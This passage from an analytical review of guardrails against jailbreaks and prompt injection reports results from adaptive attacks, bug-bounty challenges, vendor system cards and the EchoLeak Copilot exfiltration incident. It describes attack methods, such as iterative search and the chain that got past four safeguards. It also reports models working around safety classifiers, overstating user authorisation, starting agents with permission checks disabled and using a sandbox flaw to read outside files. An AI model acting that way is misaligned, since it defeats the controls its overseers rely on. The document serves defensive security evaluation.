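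### Twelve published defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three add text to the prompt, three retrain the model, and four are separate detectors. The other two, including MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. The researchers used programs that proposed a text, received feedback from the defended system and tried to improve the text. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

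The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, the fine-tuned model with the best balance on AgentDyn, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's standard attack to 96% with the automated attacks.

The table shows AgentDojo results, in percent, for guards that check an agent from outside. The "search" attacker could try up to 800 texts in each scenario.

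| Guard | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| ProtectAI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many tasks as the unguarded one. PromptGuard stopped very few attacks, though it hardly reduced the number of completed tasks. Testing with a fixed attack can make a newer model look safer than it is. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a guard, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

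With the agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of its paper and code. An attacker who knows how MELON works can try to make its two runs differ.

Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 800 texts worked, so a rate of 94% doesn't mean that PromptGuard misses 94% of hostile messages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success was 13 with no guard and between 20 and 46 with one of the five guards, or about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many. That increase would matter if a stranger had only one chance to write to Nadia's assistant, but it matters much less if the stranger can first test texts on a copy of the assistant.

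### People against the same defences

The competitors and the search program attacked the same defence in 29 scenarios. Each scenario had at least one successful competitor, while the program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

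The competitors did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, so their success is evidence about persistent, inventive attackers more than about informed ones. Attackers who knew the defences would presumably have needed fewer attempts.

The share of submissions that succeeded was lower with MELON for five of the six models, but higher with PromptGuard for five of six. With MELON, it ranged from 0% to 2.4% across models, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% in the same scenario without it. A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the increase with PromptGuard probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. The figures cover only one scenario per defence, which is too few to rank the two.

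### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues gave their programs ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much computing power an attack would need. The search program also received each detector's confidence score. That is realistic for PromptGuard, which anyone can download, but less so for a guard that a company keeps on its own servers. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the success rates for different types of defence aren't comparable.

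They still consider detectors useful as part of a larger defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they report that combining several did not solve the problem.

None of the 12 defences divides the work among several reasoning reviewers, as MAS-Guard does, and none could change during the test. The researchers also left out CaMeL and other designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because attacks on them would inevitably fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They recommend testing such designs on tasks in which the plan depends partly on what the agent reads.

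### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a guard can resist informed attackers comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a guard for one narrow subject, information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They built it as follows:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
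2. A language model writes many sample requests and replies of each kind, and software varies them by translation, rewording and known jailbreak styles.
3. The developers train two classifiers on these samples. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers. The guard therefore adapts with each round of retraining, though the classifiers give scores and do not reason.

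Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype for prizes of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. They told the attackers how the system was built. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get useful answers to all ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

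None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, although nine contained answers to more than six. Many of the better reports exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long replies that happened to contain the right terms. One report's apparent complete success was due to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A company that installs a good classifier badly could have the same problem.

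Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a week-long test in February 2025, when the company invited the public to attack a guarded model. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions it was meant to refuse in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. A prototype of the guard had been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

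The version that withstood thousands of hours of attacks refused nearly half of its users' requests, and the usable version was broken in less than a week. Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in response to the attacks.

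### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that further attacks on the original design had produced 13 high-risk breaches. These were methods that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. A main weakness was that the second classifier read the reply without the request, so a reply in coded language could look harmless.

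The new system works in three steps:

1. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal state, scores every conversation as the model writes. This costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computation.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the request and the reply together.
3. Software combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and blocks the reply if the total is too high.

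The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues attacked. The refusal rates come from production traffic.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
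| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. They found one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

The ranking of the final system is less certain than the table suggests. If it were no better than the original design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none (assuming independent attempts). The cost saving is much better established. The refusal rate is low in absolute terms, but the improvement is smaller than the paper's headline comparison with 0.38% implies, since the original design's rate in the same table is 0.073%.

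Experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method that requires only feedback on whether the guard has blocked an input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. That weakens any claim based on hours of human effort, because a program can keep trying with little human involvement.

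The time needed to find a jailbreak is still the best available measure of progress in preventing them. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These testers are specialists with their own tools, so comparing their six hours with a prize-hunter's 30 hours doesn't show which system is stronger.

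### A public competition on planted instructions

No comparable record exists for a guard against indirect injection, but one does for the models that such guards protect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeded only if this text made the agent do something harmful. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of it.

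Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

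Unlike a stranger writing to Nadia, the attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they could plant only one text and could not follow it up. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of that kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Attack texts that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that such texts exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions.

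This is a concern for a guard that runs on a smaller model than the agent, because text that can hijack a strong agent may well fool a weaker reviewer too. However, the competition did not test reviewers, and judging a message is a different task from acting on it.

### Rules enforced by ordinary software

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, which checks each tool call against rules written for the task, would withstand attacks better than a detector. In June 2026 they ran it on AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack used a single handwritten template aimed at the rule-writing model, the part of Progent that an attacker can influence. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

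| Task group | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was weaker on average than the standard one, which suggests it wasn't a very good attack. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording meant to reassure the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. In the office tasks, the agent followed none of the planted instructions even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two groups, which have eight user tasks each.

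Some of the protection may also come from the agent doing less. Task completion under the standard attack fell from 45.2% without Progent to 27.1% with it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and they call the result consistent with their view, not proof of it. Progent's own developers had found that adaptive attacks on GPT-4o succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Neither group tried an optimised attack like the ones Nasr and colleagues used. Narisetty and colleagues name a second gap, an attack that does harm using only actions the rules allow.

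A fixed rule also did better than defences that relied on a model's judgement in a test of protecting secrets hidden in a model's instructions. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that learned from the replies over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each, though it wasn't told which defence it faced. Five defences that relied on a model's judgement failed after between 39 and 277 rounds. A filter that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts, half of them with the other defences also on.

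That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in the reply word for word, which is what the filter looks for. Both the filter and the scoring would miss an encoded secret. The experiment does show that exact matching reliably catches exact copies. It also shows that short tests are misleading, since none of the five had fully failed after 25 rounds.

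The paper's results are also more favourable to model-based defences than its conclusion is. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attempts extracted only fragments of the instructions and none of the three secrets.

### Guards made of several agents

Very few tests of this kind cover guardrails with several model-driven components. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) reports one. The system's input agent compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks, then with summaries of known attack strategies. Its output agent compares replies with stored harmful ones. The system updates itself by collecting new jailbreaks and papers from the web. When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system stores that prompt for future updates.

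With fixed attacks, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older small model, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. When it started with no stored examples, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 hostile prompts. It did worst against PAIR and TAP, two published methods that keep revising a prompt in response to the target model. Its detection rate for PAIR ranged from 70% to 77%.

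Chang and colleagues then tested their guard against two attacks designed to defeat it. One was meant to confuse the input agent and never worked reliably. The other reworded jailbreaks so that they no longer resembled the stored ones. More of these got past the first comparison, but the input agent as a whole caught at least as many as before. The rewording targeted only the first comparison, so an attacker who optimised against both checks at once might do better.

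The output agent was not tested against adaptive attacks, and it looks weaker than the input agent. It caught only 15.9% of the jailbreaks that the input agent missed and that produced harmful replies. The system can learn from its mistakes only when the output agent detects them, so it would not learn from most of them. The system also picks public datasets by popularity and adds them without human review, which could give an attacker another way to attack it.

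*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for groups of medical agents, in which a checker compares each interpretation of a case with the recorded observations. Three attacks, each written with knowledge of one step of the defence, succeeded in 19–52% of cases without the defence and 3–14% with it. Another attacker knew nothing about the defence but could rewrite the attack text up to five times after seeing the system's answer. This attacker succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it.

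The defence helped in both tests, but the uninformed attacker who could retry did much better than the informed one who could not. A handful of attacks that the defence's developers write once is therefore a mild test, even if those attacks take the design into account. Five rewrites are also far fewer than the 800 tries in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

### Claims that survive and claims nobody has tested

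PromptGuard, ProtectAI, Model Armor and MELON all failed in most scenarios once the attacker could search for a text that worked. PIGuard did only somewhat better, and agents using it completed far fewer tasks. These results contradict the claim that a detector can nearly eliminate prompt injection, but not the more modest claim that such detectors stop careless attackers and make others try more often.

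Anthropic's results support the claim that a well-funded guard for one narrow subject can make universal jailbreaks slow to find while refusing few honest users, but not that it prevents them. It is unclear how much carries over to injection, where the guard has to detect any instruction the user didn't want, on any subject.

One small test supports the claim that fixed rules on tool calls resist informed attackers. There is not yet a thorough, independent test of FIDES, CaMeL or RTBAS. An informed attacker would probably target the weak points described earlier, such as wrong labels, side channels and users who approve everything, rather than the rules themselves.

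The published results for AegisLLM, Task Shield and MAS-Guard cover only fixed attacks. Like MELON's before October 2025, their low attack success rates don't show how well they would resist attackers who know the defence. Only a test could show whether their several checks resist such attackers better than a single detector does.

The main claim for adaptive guardrails, that they can learn faster than attackers, is also untested. HARD had stopped learning before it faced an adaptive attacker. Membrane and GuardrailAgent learned while under attack, but the attack methods did not change in response. Anthropic's public demonstration came closest to a realistic contest, but the company deliberately kept the guardrail fixed. A proper test would let both sides revise their methods for weeks. It would count the attacks that succeeded before each repair and the legitimate requests that the guardrail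 refused after it.

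## Measurements from production systems and model developers

Attackers send only a small part of most applications' traffic, and the tests above show little about how a guardrail treats everyone else. *Persona Guardrail*, which researchers at Uber published in October 2026, is one of the few papers with figures from a guardrail in daily use. It protects several customer-facing agents, and its policy mainly describes each agent's job. A ride-booking assistant, for example, may help with bookings but not give medical advice. The guard works as follows:

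1. A language model reads the agent's code, instructions and tools, then drafts a plain-language list of permitted purposes. Developers add a list of forbidden ones, which covers known attacks and, if they wish, off-topic requests.
2. The guard runs in "shadow mode", in which it judges real traffic but blocks nothing. Developers add legitimate requests that the draft missed.
3. Once the guard is active, a language model compares each request with the lists and allows or blocks it before the agent receives it.
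4. The same model checks the agent's reply before the user gets it.
5. Another model groups the guard's errors and proposes changes to a copy of the policy.

The revised copy must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic that weren't used in the revision. A person then reviews it, and it runs in shadow mode and a limited release before replacing the old policy. Uber also limits how many examples can come from any one source, which makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the guard with planted examples. HARD and AgentGuardian lacked most of these precautions. The precautions presumably slow each revision, but Uber's paper doesn't report how long a revision takes or how much revisions have improved the guard in production.

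The live check is only loosely agentic. To save time, the model outputs a single token, allow or block, without writing out any reasoning.

### Choosing a model under a time limit

Users wait for both checks, so Uber wanted 90% of the guard's calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic host could not do this consistently because of network and serving delays. The researchers compared five open models that they could run themselves:

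| Model | Legitimate requests approved (three test sets) | Off-topic requests wrongly approved | Generic attacks wrongly approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

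The chosen model approved more attacks than any other. The only serious alternative, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved about half as many but was too slow. In the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them attacks, the chosen model would let through 150 attacks and block about 10,000 legitimate requests, while Qwen3-VL-30B would let through 70 attacks and block about 40,000 legitimate requests. These figures assume that the models perform as they did on the tested attacks and on a random sample of legitimate requests. Uber's choice looks sensible for customer service even apart from the delay, but a bank whose agent can move money might choose differently.

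Uber later made the guard faster by storing and reusing the model's work on the instructions and policy text, which make up about 93% of its input. One processor handled 50 calls a second, enough to check over two million exchanges a day at two calls each. At that rate, the median call took about 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude network and application delays, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95 milliseconds in the table.

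### What the PAGE benchmark measures

To test the guard, the researchers built PAGE, a set of 2,180 labelled messages for agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main comparison uses 2,000 of them, about half legitimate. Each version of the guard uses the same model to judge the messages but gives it a different policy. The figures are percentages.

| Policy given to the model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Forbidden messages approved | Legitimate messages blocked |
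|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7 | 92.6 | 57.3 | 25.0 | 3.7 |
| Permitted purposes | 93.2 | 96.8 | 83.3 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Permitted purposes, revised | 95.9 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Forbidden purposes | 71.2 | 87.2 | 14.5 | 49.0 | 8.7 |
| Permitted and forbidden purposes | 94.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 2.0 | 8.2 |

The revised list reduced the number of forbidden messages wrongly approved from 249 (25.0%) to 47 (4.7%). This drop overstates the gain in security, because about 180 of the 202 extra messages caught were off-topic, such as a hotel booking sent to a banking agent, and only about 22 were attacks. The share of attacks missed fell from 7.4% to 3.0%, a useful but much smaller improvement.

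A list of forbidden purposes did worse than no list, even at catching attacks. The model may have treated anything missing from the list as permitted. Adding it to the list of permitted purposes caught more attacks but more than doubled the number of legitimate messages blocked. Uber's live policies contain both kinds of list, although the researchers conclude from PAGE that the list of permitted purposes alone works best.

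PAGE's labels come from the same list of permitted purposes that the guard enforces. A guard that correctly applied a badly written list would therefore still score well, while the model given only a general description was scored against a list it never received. The researchers also revised the list after studying the guard's errors on PAGE. When they repeated the revision using separate halves of the data for revision and testing, accuracy rose from 92.4% with the first list to 96.0% with the revised one, so overfitting probably explains little of the gain.

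A further 180 messages combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. The guard blocked 92.2% of them outright. Blocking the whole message is right if the addition is an attack, but a customer who adds an idle question to a booking request would have the booking request blocked too.

The test didn't cover indirect injection. PAGE borrows its four settings from AgentDojo but doesn't run any tools, and the guard doesn't inspect tool calls or their results. If the guard protected Nadia's assistant, it would approve her request for a summary and then check the summary. Between those two checks, a stranger's message could make the assistant forward her invoices.

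The researchers tested the guard against attackers who knew its design. They gave several language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, different amounts of information and several turns to get past the guard. Knowing the exact list of permitted purposes helped the attackers most, but even then the guard blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable one. However, the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of first-turn attacks, so an attacker with an unrestricted model would be a harder test.

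### Uber's results in production

Uber reports that in production the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of requests and has a false-approval rate below 2%. The paper gives no sample size or time period, and it doesn't state what the 2% is a share of. For PAGE, the false-approval rate is a share of forbidden messages. If the production rate is instead a share of all traffic, it would tell readers very little, because a guard that blocks nothing would have a rate of only 1% when one request in a hundred breaks the rules.

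The 1% false-block figure may also be incomplete. To keep delays short, the system rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before the guard's model processes it, and 2.1% of production prompts exceed that limit. The paper doesn't say whether the 1% includes these rejections. If most of these prompts are legitimate and rejecting them makes the user's request fail, the figure can't include them, because they alone would push it above 1%.

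To estimate either rate, someone has to decide which verdicts were wrong. At Uber, a stronger model judges samples of traffic without being given the guard's verdict. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. This is better than treating the guard's verdicts as correct, but reviewers will find an attack that both models missed only if it is in the sample of agreements.

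### Why repeated attempts matter

Uber's figures count single messages, but an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5, in which planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*. This gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The first prediction is close to the measured rate, but the second is far too high.

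The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. If each attempt on target *i* succeeds with probability *qᵢ*, the expected share of targets broken after *k* attempts on each is the average of 1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)^*k*. This share is never higher than it would be if every target had the average probability, because extra attempts gain nothing on targets already broken and little on those that almost never break. Suppose that 37% of targets never break and the other 63% break on 7.5% of attempts. The expected share broken is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as measured.

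Other explanations are possible. An attacker who runs out of ideas and repeats similar texts also gains less from each new attempt, and an attack might succeed against some of the 37% after a thousand attempts. Still, a company should find out which of its agent's tasks are vulnerable, since an average rate hides them.

The single-attempt rate also depends heavily on the attacks. In the public competition described earlier, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded.

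### Attack success against newer Claude models

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published with the model in February 2026, breaks down attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat's headline calls Anthropic the only developer that publishes such numbers, so the most detailed evidence comes from a company testing its own products.

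Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers two layers of protection. Probes inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. "Auto mode" combines the two. In the table, "on" means auto mode for browsing and probes alone for the other settings.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, off | Scenarios broken, off | Attempts that succeeded, on | Scenarios broken, on |
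|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only two more scenarios. Their protection matters mainly when an attacker gets few tries, as was true of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

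The coding attacker is a program from the security company Gray Swan. It practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, an advantage few real attackers have, and then ran unchanged against Fable 5.1. The browsing result of zero is limited evidence of protection, because the attacks came from tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

Gray Swan also compared models from different developers on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others it was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection probes, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public.

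These figures are for the previous version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor on November 9. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the successor's system card has a section on prompt injection.

### How one safeguard can weaken another

In the older coding test, attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Claude Sonnet 5, where only 0.3% of attempts succeeded. The gap comes mostly from another safeguard, which passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a classifier detects possible misuse for hacking. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests were passed to Opus 4.8, and the figures imply that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of them. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

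The comparison isn't controlled, because the classifier determined which requests went to the older model and may have sent it the more aggressive attacks. Gray Swan's attacker had also practised on older Claude models. On the fixed set of attacks, the two models did equally well. Even so, Anthropic accepts that the safeguards interact badly and says it is working on the problem. A guard that refused the flagged requests wouldn't have this weakness, but it would turn away more legitimate users.

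An agent can also undermine its own safeguards. Anthropic monitored internal use and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. However, a reference monitor must be tamper-proof, so a check that the agent can disable does not qualify as one.

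### Delay, refusals and approvals

Developers both tighten and loosen their safeguards after release. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. In July, the company added a classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, it cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

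The July figure comes from testing the repair against the attack that prompted it, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new attacks. The August change suggests that the original guard blocked a large number of requests that Anthropic later decided to allow.

False alarms can lower a model's performance even when the user still gets an answer. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows the effect. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The computing overhead of a guard can be much smaller, at roughly 1% for the latest Constitutional Classifiers.

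Delay matters more for agents than for chatbots. Uber's guard runs twice per exchange, and most users wouldn't notice a delay of a tenth of a second. If a guard reasoned for two seconds about every tool call and every result, a twelve-step task would take 48 seconds longer. Developers can shorten this delay by using a smaller guard, checking fewer steps or letting the agent continue while the check runs. Each option gives up some protection, and letting the agent continue works only for actions that it can undo.

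Asking the user to confirm actions avoids some wrong refusals but leads to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. Suppose Nadia's assistant asks her to confirm 40 actions each working day, and an attacker prompts one in 10,000 of those actions. On average, she would correctly approve requests for about a year before reaching one she should refuse, and by then she would probably have stopped reading them carefully.

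The remedy is to ask users less often and only about actions that matter. In auto mode, now the default in Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier blocks dangerous calls. Uber's guard never asks the user anything, and its human reviewers approve changes to the policy instead of individual actions. The reviewers have far fewer decisions and more time for each, but they can't catch an individual bad action as it happens.

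### Attacks that nobody notices

Production records can show how often a guard blocked something, how long it took and how many users complained. They can't directly show how many attacks succeeded, since undetected attacks look like ordinary requests. Fewer blocks could mean that attackers have given up or have found a method the guard doesn't detect.

When a researcher said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined his examples and reviewed recent usage more widely. SecurityWeek reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content this way. This is somewhat reassuring, because the review would probably have found a widespread and obvious failure. It is much weaker evidence that a few careful attackers didn't succeed with requests that looked harmless.

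Reviewing a random sample of allowed requests helps only if the sample is large. If reviewers check 1,000 requests and find no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 missed attacks per million allowed requests. Reviewers must also be able to recognise an attack, which is hard if the harm happened in an unrecorded tool call.

The Fable 5.1 system card describes an incident in which the model used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. An outside partner discovered this, rather than Anthropic's own tests. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner's investigation found that the previous model, Fable 5, had already used the same flaw without being noticed.

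## What incident reports show

Security researchers have found most of the publicly documented ways private data could leak from an LLM application. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell guardrails, so they have a commercial reason to make a flaw sound serious. Their findings are still useful, particularly when the product's maker has confirmed the flaw by fixing it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

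Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats and passing what it finds to a language model. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can get text into those searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot leak the company's internal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

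The employee didn't have to click anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the stranger's email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in it. As Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains, this put everything in the model's context at risk, including the chat history and any files that Copilot had retrieved. The attack got past four safeguards:

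| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email read like business instructions to a person |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links from answers | It missed some ways of writing a link |
| Browser policy | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service could fetch content from other servers |
| Source references | Show the user where an answer came from | The model obeyed a request not to mention the email |

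The gap in the browser policy allowed the theft to happen without a click, because browsers load images automatically. The list of approved sites had more than two dozen entries, several of which covered whole groups of sites. To find the gap, someone would have had to check what every service behind those entries could do.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, found no evidence of real attacks in the public record. They call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. It was real-world in that it worked against a widely used product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

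Reddy and Gujral think that human approval or a stricter list of approved sites would have stopped the automatic theft, but that labelling outside text or scanning outgoing data for secrets would not. They based this on public accounts and ran no experiments, although one passage refers to "our tests".

They contradict themselves on the simplest remedy, which is to exclude strangers' emails when the assistant answers questions about internal matters. In their table of controls, they list this as failing to stop the theft, but in the text they say it would defeat EchoLeak by design. The text is probably right, since an email that never reaches the model can't affect its answer. With this rule, Nadia's assistant could still summarise a stranger's message when she asked, but it couldn't read that message and her invoices together.

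Aim Security launched its research division with a press release that featured EchoLeak. Ravia recommends the company's own guardrail against this kind of attack but gives no test results for it. He concedes that such an email is inherently hard to detect, because its instructions could easily be meant for the recipient.

### Invariant Labs' experiments with WhatsApp

In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that had helped build AgentDojo, attacked desktop assistants connected to WhatsApp through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two experiments.

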